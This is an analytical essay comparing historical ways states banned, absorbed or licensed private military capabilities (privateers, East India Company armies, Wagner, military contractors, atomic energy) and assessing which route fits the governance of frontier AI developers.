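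Supporters of the change argued that one state should have one army, and that the protest proved a local force could not be trusted. Outram rejected the second point, writing that the men had misbehaved because they thought the government had treated them unjustly, and that royal regiments would have done the same. Other opponents cared more about the governor-general's power. Colebrooke warned that in a European war Britain would pull royal troops out of India, while a local force would stay. Critics also put the extra cost at about £200,000 a year.

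The Council of India unanimously opposed the measure, but Wood went ahead. The Act of 1858 let him overrule the Council on most matters if he recorded his reasons. By keeping the Company's experienced men as advisers, the state could draw on their knowledge without giving them a veto.

Officers had less reason to revolt than the rank and file, because the Act protected their pay and promotion. But the state was abolishing many of the regiments in which they expected to rise. The Spectator reported in June 1861 that Colonel Sykes had asked Wood about 1,225 officers who would lose their posts under the amalgamation order of that April. Wood denied that the order was to blame, since most of the Bengal regiments had disappeared in the rebellion. Many officers moved to a new Staff Corps, a list of no fixed size from which the government filled military and civil posts. Chesney considered the change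 nominal for those who joined at the start, because they kept their existing appointments. Officers kept complaining until at least 1865.

Chesney's figures show how different the force looked by about 1870.

| Force in India | 1857 | About 1870 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian troops | About 235,000 | Under 120,000 |
| European troops | About 45,000 | About 61,000 |
| European infantry battalions | 22 | 52 |
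| British cavalry regiments | 4 | 11 |

After the rebellion, the Crown saw Indian troops as a danger and rebuilt the army it had acquired, reducing the number of Indian soldiers for every European from about five to about two. The first row slightly understates the cut, because the later figure includes a contingent from the state of Hyderabad and the earlier one does not. A new police force took over some of the soldiers' former duties, such as guarding treasuries and escorting money.

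### Russia's order to Wagner

Even a state with a large army can fail to absorb a private force peacefully. The Wagner Group was a Russian military contractor run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. It fought in Syria, Ukraine and several African countries, although Russian law did not provide for private military companies. In Ukraine it recruited heavily from prisons, and in May 2023 it captured most of what remained of the city of Bakhmut after months of fighting.

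On 10 June 2023 the defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, ordered all volunteer formations fighting in Ukraine to sign contracts with his ministry by 1 July. Prigozhin refused the next day, and President Vladimir Putin then publicly supported the order. On 23 June Prigozhin accused the ministry of attacking a Wagner camp, which it denied. Within hours his men had occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don. A column drove toward Moscow and shot down several military aircraft. It turned back on 24 June after the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, brokered a deal. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Prigozhin was to move to Belarus. Putin offered the fighters a choice of signing with the ministry, going home or going to Belarus.

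Leadership is the clearest difference from 1859. Prigozhin owned the business, commanded the loyalty of its officers and had a large public following, and the order threatened all three. The protesting soldiers in India could refuse to serve, but they had no such leader to march them on Calcutta. The Company's former directors had accepted the transfer, several of them now advised the government, and the officers did not join the protest.

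Russia also depended more on Wagner than Britain did on the Company's European troops. It had relied on Wagner at Bakhmut, and with most of its army in Ukraine, it had few troops on the road to Moscow. Britain had about 100,000 European soldiers in India in August 1859, so it could spare the 10,000 who left. But Wagner also depended on the Russian state, which Putin said after the mutiny had paid it about 86 billion roubles in a year. Wagner's troops had left Bakhmut by early June, which may be why the ministry chose that moment to act.

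Britain preserved the soldiers' pay and conditions but did not ask for their consent. Russia asked each fighter to sign a contract, but gave them only three weeks and offered Prigozhin nothing for the loss of his command. Prigozhin claimed that no more than 2 percent of his men had agreed to sign. He had a stake in that figure, and the men's choice is weak evidence of what they wanted because they made it under a commander who opposed the contract. Both governments offered a way out only after the force had resisted.

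These two cases differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most. Wagner's leadership is the most likely explanation for the violence, because unhappy soldiers in India, who had no command of their own, had protested without starting a war. Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died in a plane crash on 23 August 2023. After their deaths, the defense ministry absorbed much of the group's work in Africa.

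### What made the takeover possible

Prior supervision made the takeover much easier in Britain. Officials at the Board of Control already dealt with the Company's armies, debts and letters, so the government knew what it was acquiring and could keep the existing rules in force. Because Wagner operated outside Russian law, the defense ministry had no comparable routine of control and was trying to establish its authority and absorb the force in a single step. Britain still faced a protest from the soldiers, because the Board had supervised the Company but had little to do with the men it employed.

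The crisis of 1857 explains when the Crown took over the Company's armies better than it explains why the Crown was able to. Parliament could have ended the Company's rule at each renewal of its powers, most recently in 1853, but chose to wait. The rebellion discredited the Company and broke up most of its largest army within a few months. Wagner, by contrast, had more prestige than the ministry trying to absorb it. It had just won a battle when Shoigu issued his order, and Prigozhin was blaming the ministry for the army's failures.

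Britain could also run the force it took over, because it had royal generals and regiments already in India and Indian revenues to pay for everything. Russia also had an army and the money, so this condition seems necessary but not sufficient.

Whether staff stayed depended on their alternatives. Officials and officers had pensions and seniority that the Act carried over, and no other employer offered a comparable career in India. Private soldiers had less to lose by leaving, and thousands left once the state allowed it. The staff of an AI company would not need the state's permission to leave.

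## Licensing: how states regulate military contractors

When the British government first considered regulating military contractors, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office set out options in *Private Military Companies* (2002), a Green Paper, or consultation document, that did not choose among them. A passage that White (2016) quotes in *Regulation of the Private Military and Security Sector* describes the centuries when privateers were hard to tell from pirates and corporations commanded armies that could threaten states. The government did not expect those conditions to return, but it thought regulation would be safer while the industry was still small.

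British military contractors' revenues rose from an estimated $320 million before the Iraq war to more than $1.6 billion by March 2004, according to the UN *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2009). British diplomats were relying on these firms by the time Britain chose a policy on them.

### Britain's six options

The Green Paper followed a scandal. Sandline, a British company, had delivered arms to forces loyal to the president of Sierra Leone in breach of a UN embargo, and in 1999 a committee of MPs asked the government how it might control such firms. The government came up with six options:

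1. A ban on military activity abroad.
2. A ban on recruiting people for military activity abroad.
3. A licensing regime, in which a firm would need permission for each contract, as arms exporters do.
4. Registration and notification, in which firms would tell the government what contracts they were bidding for, so that it could react.
5. A general licence for a company, not for each contract.
6. Self-regulation through a voluntary code of conduct.

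A full ban was the most direct option, but the government saw many problems with it. Prosecutors would struggle to collect evidence in a war zone, and Parliament would have to define military activity. A ban could also leave friendly governments without help, and British arms exporters could lose business because weapons buyers usually want training too. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, suggested in his foreword that licences might help separate reputable firms from disreputable ones.

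MPs on the Foreign Affairs Committee wanted licences combined with a ban on armed combat operations, as The Independent reported. The UK Government agreed in its reply, *Ninth Report of the Foreign Affairs Committee* (2002), that banning all private military activity would be counterproductive. The government then took seven years to propose anything. During that time, a minister told Parliament that national armed forces did not always have the capacity to protect reconstruction work in places such as Iraq (Hansard (2004)). He said that the industry's growth strengthened the case for regulating it.

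In April 2009 the British government proposed a voluntary code, which it would agree with the industry and monitor. It rated licensing "low impact, low feasibility". The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Human Rights Annual Report 2008* sets out its reasons. The government expected firms to break the terms of their licences abroad, where evidence was hard to get and extradition might be impossible. It thought firms might also move their contracts offshore or subcontract the work. It considered the cost of licensing out of proportion to the problem, and expected firms left off an approved list to sue. A new government confirmed the choice of a voluntary code in September 2010 and promised to review it after two years (Hansard 2010).

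White attributes the outcome to a stronger industry with more lobbying influence, and to a Conservative-led government looking for the cheapest option after the financial crisis. But Labour ministers had already made the choice, so the change of government cannot explain it. Dependence on contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan fits the timing better.

Britain did not license its contractors under the definition used here, since a firm needed no permission to work. The government relied on its power as a customer. David Miliband, the foreign secretary in 2009, told MPs that the best sanction was the loss of contracts from Britain and other major governments. But the UN Working Group found that Britain regularly hired only four or five of its roughly forty large international contractors. The rest worked for foreign governments, companies and aid agencies, which had not promised to follow the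 code.

The Foreign Office was not a strict customer either. In 2007, when managers at the contractor KBR were accused of abusing Iraqi women who worked at the British embassy in Baghdad, it left the investigation to KBR. Human Rights Watch told MPs that KBR had disciplined none of its managers, while the complainant and local witnesses had lost their jobs. The Foreign Office insisted it had handled the matter correctly. When other allegations followed in 2009, it put two of its own officials on the investigating team, and KBR dismissed five people. The Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that losing business was not a sufficient sanction and that legislation was necessary.

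### How an American firm gets permission

The United States licenses military services under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which were written for arms exports. If an American firm trains a foreign army or another country's border troops, ITAR treats the training much like a weapons sale.

The firm first has to work out whether this is a "defense service". The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Defense service*, includes military training of regular or irregular foreign forces, military advice, and helping foreigners to use or repair weapons. The State Department (2024) proposed a new definition, but the old one was still in force in June 2026. Training border troops to fight clearly falls within the old definition, and a firm that is unsure can ask the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls for a ruling.

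The firm must then register with the Directorate, even if it plans only one job. A new registrant pays $3,000 a year. Registration does not authorize any work, but the Directorate will not consider an application without it.

To apply, the firm submits its proposed contract, usually as a technical assistance agreement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services* lists what the agreement must contain, including a specific description of the assistance, the countries involved and the duration. If the deal is worth $500,000 or more, the firm must also make a statement about any political contributions, fees or commissions. If classified material is involved, the foreign government must give written assurances about how it will use the material and that it will not pass it on.

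The Directorate then reviews the application. The government must also notify Congress of some agreements, including those to manufacture significant military equipment abroad. It must then wait at least fifteen days if the client is a NATO member or another close ally, or at least thirty days for any other country. Congress can block the deal by passing a joint resolution.

To be approved, the contract must say that it cannot take effect or change without the department's written consent, and that the client cannot pass the service on to other foreigners without permission. Officials can use a program called Blue Lantern to check how the client uses what it bought.

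The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Policies and Processes* lets the department suspend or revoke a licence without notice for reasons of national security or foreign policy, or whenever it considers this "otherwise advisable". The firm has thirty days to ask for reconsideration, but it cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging a federal agency in court. Letters of marque were also revocable at will, but a court examined each capture. American export law has no similar routine hearing on what a contractor did abroad.

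A firm that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1.2 million per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Wilful violations can also lead to prison. The department can debar a firm from all work under the regulations, generally for three years, and reinstatement is not automatic, according to the rule reproduced by FindLaw. Its policy is to debar firms after a criminal conviction (State Department, 2023). But it can make exceptions for overriding foreign policy or national security interests, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export violations net defense trade ban for 16 persons* explains, so the rules already allow for a firm that the government does not want to lose.

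### South Africa's ban and permits

South Africa combined a ban with licensing. Its Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998 was largely a response to Executive Outcomes, a company of former South African soldiers that had fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone. The Act banned mercenary activity, which it defined as taking part in an armed conflict as a combatant for private gain. It also banned recruiting, training or financing mercenaries.

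Other help to a party in an armed conflict, such as advice, training or logistics, required permission case by case. A firm needed approval before it offered its services and again before it signed a contract. The defense minister decided each application in consultation with the committee of ministers that controlled arms exports. The Act applied to South Africans abroad as well as firms at home, so citizens could not avoid it by moving their offices out of the country.

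South Africa has rarely enforced its law. In 2003 a court fined a man who had recruited fighters for a war in Ivory Coast. In January 2005 Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty over his part in financing a helicopter linked to a coup plot in Equatorial Guinea. He received a fine of three million rand and a suspended sentence. Miliband was therefore wrong when he told MPs in 2009 that he believed South Africa had brought no prosecutions, but his broader complaint about weak enforcement had some basis. White told the same inquiry that loopholes and insignificant penalties had undermined both the South African and the American systems.

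Even less information is available on applications and approvals. But thousands of South Africans worked for foreign security firms in Iraq after 2003, and few of them appear to have had permission. In 2006 Parliament passed a stricter law to replace the 1998 Act, and the president signed it the following year. More than a decade later the government had still not brought it into force, so the 1998 Act remained the law.

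### Montreux and the Code of Conduct

International rules for contractors are weaker than either national system. Seventeen states agreed the Montreux Document in September 2008, after talks led by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and close to sixty had endorsed it by the mid-2020s. It restates the existing legal duties of states that hire contractors, host them or have them on their company registers, and recommends good practices, including licensing. Britain's choice not to license contractors looks odd, because it was among the document's main supporters. The document creates no new obligations and has no inspectors or penalties.

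The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers, adopted in November 2010, commits the companies that sign it to limit their use of force, vet their staff and respect human rights. About 500 had signed by the end of 2012, roughly a third of them British. Signing placed few demands on them until 2013, when governments, companies and campaign groups set up an association in Geneva to oversee the Code. The three hold equal numbers of seats on its board.

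Commercial auditors do most of the inspecting. In Britain, a national accreditation service approves certification companies, which check contractors against an American or an international standard. Simmonds's ministerial statement, *Private Security Companies*, described the aim as a voluntary system with independent audits. The director of the British industry group said auditors visited contractors every six months, including in the field, and spoke to clients and human rights organizations. White was less impressed by the results. In early 2016 the group had more than sixty members, but only five of those working on land had a certificate.

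An association's main sanction is expulsion, which does not stop a firm from trading. White cites Blackwater, the American contractor that renamed itself Xe Services in 2009 and Academi in 2011. The example shows that a company can survive a ruined reputation, but it is weak evidence about expulsion because no association had expelled Blackwater.

A company loses more from being expelled when its customers require membership. The US State Department has made membership a condition of its main contracts for guarding diplomats, and Switzerland requires its security companies that work abroad to sign the Code. Without such government requirements, the Code is voluntary and covers only the firms that want to be respectable. The Foreign Office estimated that self-regulation could cover 90 percent of the industry, but White suspects that most of the abuse comes from the other 10 percent.

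Some states want a binding treaty. The UN Human Rights Council received a draft convention in 2010 and set up a working group to discuss it. In 2017 it asked a new group to draft an international framework, without deciding whether this would be binding, and in 2023 it extended the talks by three years. Sixteen years after the first draft, no such treaty is in force. A finished treaty would still need Britain and the United States to join, because up to 80 percent of contractors were registered in those two countries, according to one estimate cited by the UN Working Group.

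### Blackwater

On 16 September 2007, Blackwater guards working for the State Department opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad, and killed seventeen Iraqi civilians. The guards said they had come under attack. The FBI found that at least fourteen of the killings were unjustified.

Export licensing did not apply because Blackwater was serving the American government, not a foreign client. Only its contract and the criminal law applied, and the criminal law had gaps. A 2004 order by the occupation authorities protected contractors from Iraqi courts. American prosecutors clearly had jurisdiction over contractors supporting the Defense Department, but these guards worked for the State Department. Within three weeks the House of Representatives passed a bill to settle the question. It never became law, though War on Want, a British campaign group, later cited it to MPs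 as a sign of how much more the Americans had done.

The Justice Department charged five guards in 2008, and a sixth pleaded guilty. State Department investigators had taken statements from the guards, who believed they would lose their jobs if they refused. A judge dismissed the case in December 2009 because prosecutors had used those statements. An appeals court revived it in 2011, and in 2014 a jury convicted four of the men, one of murder and three of manslaughter. After more appeals and two retrials, the man convicted of murder was serving a life sentence and the other three had terms of about twelve to fifteen years. President Donald Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

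The company itself faced no charges over the killings. In April 2008, with the FBI investigation still open, the State Department renewed its contract in Iraq for another year. Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, said that without private security firms the department would have to leave Iraq. In January 2009 the Iraqi government refused Blackwater an operating licence, which forced the department to give the work to other American firms when the contract ran out, one of which hired some of the same guards.

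In August 2010 Xe agreed to a $42 million settlement with the department over 288 alleged export violations, including unauthorized proposals to train troops in southern Sudan and sniper training for Taiwanese police. The maximum penalty at the time was $500,000 per violation, or $144 million in total. The department did not debar the company. Two months earlier it had awarded one of Xe's units a contract worth up to $120 million to guard American consulates in Afghanistan. In 2012 the company, by then called Academi, paid another $7.5 million to resolve related criminal charges.

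The State Department had conflicting roles as Blackwater's customer, its export regulator and the first investigator of the shooting. It had good reasons to keep the company working, and its mild treatment of Blackwater in 2010 is what one would expect from a regulator that depends on the firm it regulates. But export cases commonly settle for less than the maximum penalty, so the amount alone does not prove that dependence was the reason. Dependence also does not explain the pardons, which came more than a decade after Blackwater lost its work in Iraq.

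The events of 2009 suggest that the department depended more on the industry than on Blackwater. Several American firms could guard diplomats, so the department could replace Blackwater when Iraq forced it to. It could not have closed the whole industry without withdrawing its staff or finding soldiers to protect them. The Green Paper had described a harder case, in which a weak government relies on a single company for its security and would struggle to hold it accountable.

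### Would a ban have moved the trade?

Defenders of the present arrangements reply that a ban would only have sent contractors to countries with laxer rules. British ministers used the same argument against licensing. Lord Malloch-Brown, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs that it was hard to design regulation for a business that did most of its work offshore, because firms could register elsewhere.

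South Africa offers the closest test. Executive Outcomes closed at the end of 1998, the year the Act passed, and many South Africans with similar experience later worked for British and American firms. This fits the defenders' prediction about people but not about the company, which shut down instead of moving. But the Act may not have been the main cause of either outcome. Executive Outcomes had already lost its contracts in Angola and Sierra Leone, and the Iraq war created well-paid jobs that would have attracted former soldiers with or without the Act.

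Aegis, one of the largest British contractors, showed how easily a firm can move when it set up a holding company in Basel in 2010. Britain had no licensing law at the time, so the move is not evidence that regulation drives firms away. Switzerland's response also weakens the argument that firms will always find a laxer country. The Swiss parliament passed a law, in force since 2015, that bars security companies based in Switzerland from taking direct part in hostilities abroad. The law covers holding companies and requires firms to declare their foreign work to the government in advance.

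In 2009 the Campaign Against Arms Trade made a simpler objection, telling MPs that the government had tightened controls on arms brokers even though arms dealers could also move offshore. This shows that ministers were inconsistent, but not that the controls on brokers worked.

American law deals with relocation by regulating people as well as companies. An American who performs defense services for a foreign employer abroad still needs authorization, and the individual, not the employer, is responsible for getting it, according to Akin Gump's *DDTC Publishes New FAQs on Defense Services Performed by U.S. Persons Abroad*. ArentFox Schiff's *US Individuals Providing Defense Services Abroad Need a State Department License* describes a case in which prosecutors enforced this rule against former government employees. They had worked for an American company licensed to provide cyber services to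 the United Arab Emirates, then moved to an Emirati company and continued similar work without authorization. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, they accepted financial penalties and a ban on hacking work, gave up their security clearances and agreed never to seek new American ones.

A state can therefore penalize its own citizens for working as military contractors abroad, though the penalties work best on those who want to come home. It cannot stop a foreign company from hiring people of other nationalities.

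## Which conditions favored each route, and whether they hold for frontier AI

Britain helped to ban privateering in 1856, took over the East India Company's armies two years later, and in this century left its military contractors to a voluntary code. It chose differently each time because its circumstances differed. Six of them seem to have mattered most:

1. The state has a substitute of its own, as Britain had a navy to replace privateers.
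2. Rival states accept the same limit.
3. Outsiders can observe how the holders use the capability.
4. People and assets can pass to the state and go on working.
5. The state still needs the private holders.
6. Regulators can separate the dangerous use from the holders' ordinary business.

A state gives up less by prohibiting a private capability if it has its own substitute, and less still if the same rule binds its rivals. Absorption depends mainly on whether people and assets remain usable after the transfer to state control. A state that still needs the private holders of a capability tends to license them, because it might lose the capability by prohibiting or absorbing them. All three routes work better when the government can observe what the holders do, since it cannot enforce a rule against conduct it cannot detect. If one activity can be separated from the rest of the business,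 the government can restrict that activity alone.

| Condition | Privateering, 1856 | Company armies, 1858 | Military contractors, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own substitute | Yes for Britain and France, no for the United States | Partly: royal regiments and generals | Too few soldiers to replace them in Iraq |
| Rivals accept the limit | Yes, among the signatories | Irrelevant: the force stayed in use | No binding treaty |
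| Use is observable | Yes: captors took prizes to court | Yes, but letters took weeks or months | Poorly, in foreign war zones |
| Transfer works | Not tried | Well for property and officials, badly for European soldiers | Not tried in Britain or the United States |
| Private holders still needed | No | The troops, but not the Company | Yes |
| Dangerous use separable | Yes: ships could go back to trade | No longer an issue: the Company had stopped trading | Partly: guarding can turn into combat |
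| Route | Reservation to the state | Absorption | Licensing, or a voluntary code in Britain |

Three cases cannot prove a six-part pattern, especially one drawn from those same cases. Testing the pattern against cases that might not fit it would be fairer.

### The United States in 1856

As the pattern predicts, the United States rejected the ban on privateering in 1856 because it had a small navy and relied on privateers to make up for it. In his *Second Annual Message*, in December 1854, President Pierce told Congress that Europe's leading naval power had a fleet at least ten times the size of America's, although the two countries' foreign trade was nearly equal. He thought a promise to give up privateers made no more sense than a promise to refuse volunteers in a land war. Two years later, in his *Fourth Annual Message* (Miller Center), he still called the navy comparatively small and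 backed enlarging it.

The states that did sign fit the pattern less well. Many of them could not afford a large navy either, but they gave up privateers in return for safe neutral trade. A state without a substitute will evidently accept a ban if it gets enough in exchange. Having a substitute makes a ban easier to accept but does not guarantee acceptance. The United States had a strong navy by 1907 and still refused.

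The condition about rivals is also too strict. Egloff (2018) points out in *Cybersecurity and Non-State Actors* that the ban on privateering worked without the agreement of every great power. Privateers gained only if they could turn captured goods into something durable, and the signatories had closed their ports to them. An agreement therefore needs enough members to cut the holders off from something they depend on, and those members may not have to include the country that objects most.

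### Atomic energy, 1946 to 1964

American atomic energy is a harder test because it moved the other way, from a state monopoly to private ownership under licence. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed no private commercial use and created what *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls a "virtual Government monopoly". The government owned every reactor and production plant, and a new Atomic Energy Commission controlled the technical information. The Commission inherited the army's wartime bomb plants, so the state did not have to take over any private owners. But it still hired private corporations to run the plants, as *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983) describes. These contractors supplied much of the labor, while the government kept ownership and authority.

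No rival had accepted any limit. The Soviet Union had rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in September 1949 an American air force unit detected fallout from the first Soviet atomic test. So a state can reserve a capability to itself without its rivals' agreement, as long as it keeps using the capability. Their agreement matters much more for a ban, because the state gives up the capability too.

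In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors. Walker and Wellock attribute the change mostly to fear of falling behind other countries, above all the Soviet Union, in civilian nuclear power. The United States did not urgently need the electricity. It also helped that, according to Buck, the country had enough uranium for its weapons by then. The Cold War had first justified the government's monopoly and then led the government to give it up. The six conditions would not have predicted this, because they treat competition with rivals only as a reason to avoid a ban.

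In other ways the case fits quite well. Congress kept weapons with the state, which had everything it needed to make them, and let private companies own reactors under licence because the government wanted their capital and engineering. The companies had to lease their fuel from the government until a 1964 law let them own it. The state thus separated the dangerous use from the ordinary one by retaining control of a physical material. Congress wrote the division between weapons and reactors into law, so it is not one drawn afterwards to rescue a theory.

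The early record of nuclear licensing looks a lot like that of military contractors. The Commission had to both promote nuclear power and protect the public from it, and Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties proved incompatible in one agency. It licensed reactors in two steps, with a permit to build and a later licence to operate, so a company could start construction before anyone had answered all the safety questions. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie. The Commission granted the permit despite its own expert advisers' reservations. Its desire to create an industry was enough to affect its judgment, even before there was an existing industry for it to depend on.

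### What a single case can show

The Declaration of Paris suggests that a partial coalition can end a private practice if it controls something the practitioners need and offers reluctant states something in return. It provides little evidence about capability bans, because the signatories' navies went on capturing merchant ships.

The Company's takeover is good evidence that a government can quickly absorb a huge organization if it has spent decades learning how that organization works. It is a weaker precedent for taking over a thriving firm with eager competitors, because the Company was already finished.

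The best-known case involving military contractors, in which Blackwater guards killed civilians in Nisour Square, is a poor test of licensing because export licensing did not apply to the guards. The evidence on licensing is also skewed toward failures, since massacres are widely reported but few people hear about contracts that firms dropped because they expected to be refused a license.

### Are the routes stages?

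Licensing does not necessarily lead to stronger measures, even though privateers carried commissions for six centuries before states banned privateering, and ministers supervised the East India Company for eighty-five years before the Crown took it over.

Both examples are drawn from practices that ended, so they cannot show how often licensing leads to a ban or a takeover. Almost any activity that a state eventually bans will have been regulated beforehand, because governments usually try the milder measure first. An estimate would also have to count the licensed activities that stayed licensed.

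The sequence also runs backward. Atomic energy went from state monopoly to licensing. Private force came back after states had apparently eliminated it, which Mabee thinks should surprise anyone who accepts the usual story of a growing state monopoly. Private force may also be returning in cyberspace. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* says President Trump issued a memorandum encouraging American companies to hack foreign cybercriminal groups. The article argues that the government should go further and direct private "cyber corsairs" to retaliate for attacks.

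Licensing can make a later ban harder. Egloff describes privateering as a sticky policy. Sailors had trained for the work, investors had grown used to the returns, and owners had fitted out ships for long-distance raiding. Under Elizabeth I, officials also had a personal stake in the profits. A government that wanted to end privateering had to act against the interests of all these groups.

One narrower lesson from the Company's history does carry over, which is that supervision taught ministers what they would be taking over and so gave them an option they would not otherwise have had. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts something similar for the United States. The government would first demand information, then attach conditions to the release of models, then bring developers into its classified work. Outright nationalization would become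 a serious option only if all that failed or a crisis struck. But according to the article, a lasting system of private ownership under heavy state direction is more likely.

### Government capacity and dependence

The U.S. government does not appear to have its own model that matches the leading private ones, though the evidence is indirect. According to the Cairo Review, reports in early June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Few parts of the government have more technical talent. If the agency had an equivalent system, it would have had less reason to use one from a company that the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk a few months earlier. A secret government model could exist, but nothing in the public record points to one.

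Frontier AI is very different from atomic energy in 1946, when the government already owned the plants. The federal government can test models because leading developers voluntarily let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate theirs. But testing a model takes far less than building one, and it does not give the government a substitute for the developers' models.

The state is correspondingly dependent on private developers. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified systems when the dispute with the Pentagon began, and OpenAI has been expanding its government work. It is less clear how much the government depends on any one company. The Pentagon's willingness to blacklist Anthropic suggests it thought other suppliers would be adequate, as they were when Iraq forced the State Department to replace Blackwater. But the NSA's reported use of Mythos suggests the best model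 may be hard to replace. If one developer pulled well ahead, a threat to withdraw its licence would be much less believable.

### Rivals and the open-weight lag

The United States and China have not accepted any common limit on frontier AI. A dialogue on governing frontier models was under consideration when their presidents met in Beijing in mid-May 2026, largely because of Mythos. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, has suggested an international body modeled on the nuclear inspectorate, perhaps with China as a member. According to the Cairo Review, a basic obstacle is that American companies argue for controls by saying both that advanced AI is dangerous and that America must stay ahead of China. This gives Beijing reason to see each safety measure as an attempt to hold China back. Britain faced similar suspicion in 1856 and overcame much of it by conceding neutral rights, but the United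 States has not made a comparable offer.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they are months behind the best closed American ones. If the United States alone barred its companies from some capability, anyone might be able to download a model with the same capability within a year or so. If it absorbed a developer to keep a capability to itself, its exclusive access would be similarly brief. Open models undermine licensing less, because licensed firms can keep improving their own models. But the Cairo Review warns that when Washington interferes unpredictably with American models, foreign users have more reason to choose Chinese open ones.

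A delay of a few months can still be valuable. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, which gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. A rule that only delays access may therefore be worth having for some dangers, such as fixable software flaws, but it does less for dangers without a quick remedy.

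### What governments can see

Large training runs are fairly easy to detect for now. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) judge that governments probably have good visibility into AI projects as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to frontier development, and were assessing whether rival states could watch and sabotage each other's projects. A developer's own government has an easier task because it can demand reports. A 2023 US executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters.

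Chips may also be AI's closest equivalent to the ports of 1856. A developer cannot train a leading model without them, so countries that control the supply could enforce a limit on others that had not agreed to it. The parallel holds only while training needs so much hardware, and only for new models, because a finished model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train.

Use is harder to observe than training, and AI has no equivalent of the prize court, where a judge reviewed each of a privateer's captures. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, the government temporarily restricted access to it over a reported method of bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. By public accounts, Amazon's cloud business, a private host, had warned officials about it. An open-weight model running on someone's own computers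 has no such host to alert officials.

### Transfer and separation

A government could physically take model weights and data centers fairly easily, but it is doubtful that the researchers would stay. China's government has far more power over companies than most, yet the Cairo Review argues that it prefers to steer its developers through computing allocations, registration rules and state contracts. The article infers that Beijing worries a nationalized laboratory could fall behind, even with privileged access to chips, if it lost its best people and answered mainly to officials. It bases this on Chinese policy documents that emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and letting staff move between companies and institutes. This is weaker evidence than an actual takeover would provide, but it fits what happened in India, where the people who left were those with other options.

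Separating dangerous from ordinary use may be the hardest condition to satisfy. Finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Anthropic tried to separate the two uses by offering Mythos to trusted organizations and Fable to everyone else. The reported bypass shows why this is less secure than the arrangement for reactors. Users may be able to get past a model's safeguards through prompting, whereas a power company could not run a reactor without fuel that the government owned.

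On these readings, the pattern favors licensing. The American government needs the developers and has no substitute for them, and its main rival has not agreed to any restrictions. Absorption would probably secure the developers' computers more reliably than their staff. But the pattern also gives reasons to expect licensing to work badly, because the regulator would depend on the firms it regulated and would see little of what their customers did.

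### Where the comparison is weakest

Privateers and the Company fought under powers that a state had given them and could withdraw. AI developers never held such powers. They make and sell a generally lawful product, so a government that wants to stop them has to create and justify a new restriction. Egloff notes a similar difference for American technology companies, most of which started in an open market without close ties to the government.

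Mabee objects to separating state from private violence in early modern Europe because merchants and the political elite were closely connected. If so, a state that curtailed private force was partly rearranging its own affairs, which makes the case even less like frontier AI, where a government would be acting against companies with their own shareholders and constitutional rights. Military contractors are the better precedent on this point, since many are also ordinary firms selling a service.

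A government that confiscates model weights, unlike one that seizes a warship, cannot be sure that nobody else still has them. A ban therefore cannot recall an open-weight model, and revoking a developer's licence does not disable a stolen copy. Copying limits state control most for models that already exist. Copies do not improve by themselves, and training a better model still takes chips, skilled staff and a great deal of money, so a state may be able to control the next generation even after losing control of the present one.

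Most use of AI is also civilian, so policy mistakes would do more harm. Banning privateering took no ordinary service away from the public, and by 1858 the Company had no trade left for a takeover to disrupt. Frontier developers are tied to cloud contracts, energy deals, business software and consumer products, as the Cairo Review notes, and China's policy is to spread AI through industry, services and government. Atomic energy is only a limited precedent, because Congress passed the licensing law in 1954 and the first full-scale American nuclear power station was not finished until late 1957. The Commission could therefore write its rules before there was an industry to disrupt, while AI regulators would have to impose theirs on services that people already use every day.

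### Egloff's analogy with cyber operations

The closest developed version of this comparison is about hacking. In a 2015 paper on cybersecurity and privateering, Egloff sorts the participants by how close they are to a state. Navies correspond to military cyber units and intelligence agencies, chartered companies to large technology and telecommunications firms such as Google and Huawei, and pirates to ordinary cybercriminals. Privateers correspond to patriotic hackers and to criminals whom a government tolerates because they are useful.

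The company parallel is the most relevant to AI developers. After tracing intrusions to China in 2009, Google asked the State Department and the NSA for help, which Egloff compares to the East India Company calling on the Royal Navy. But in 2016 Apple fought the FBI in court over a dead terrorist's phone, and its chief executive claimed to speak for millions of users. Egloff's thesis treats this as a clash between a government's idea of security and a company's. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was similar, and neither company needed an army to resist the government.

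Egloff notes limits to the parallel. The 2015 paper says that chartered companies arguably have no direct modern equivalent, because today's multinationals are less attached to their home countries and must persuade foreign customers of their independence. The thesis adds that hackers, unlike privateers, can attack without physical danger, that knowledge spreads much faster now, and that people can redesign cyberspace but not the sea.

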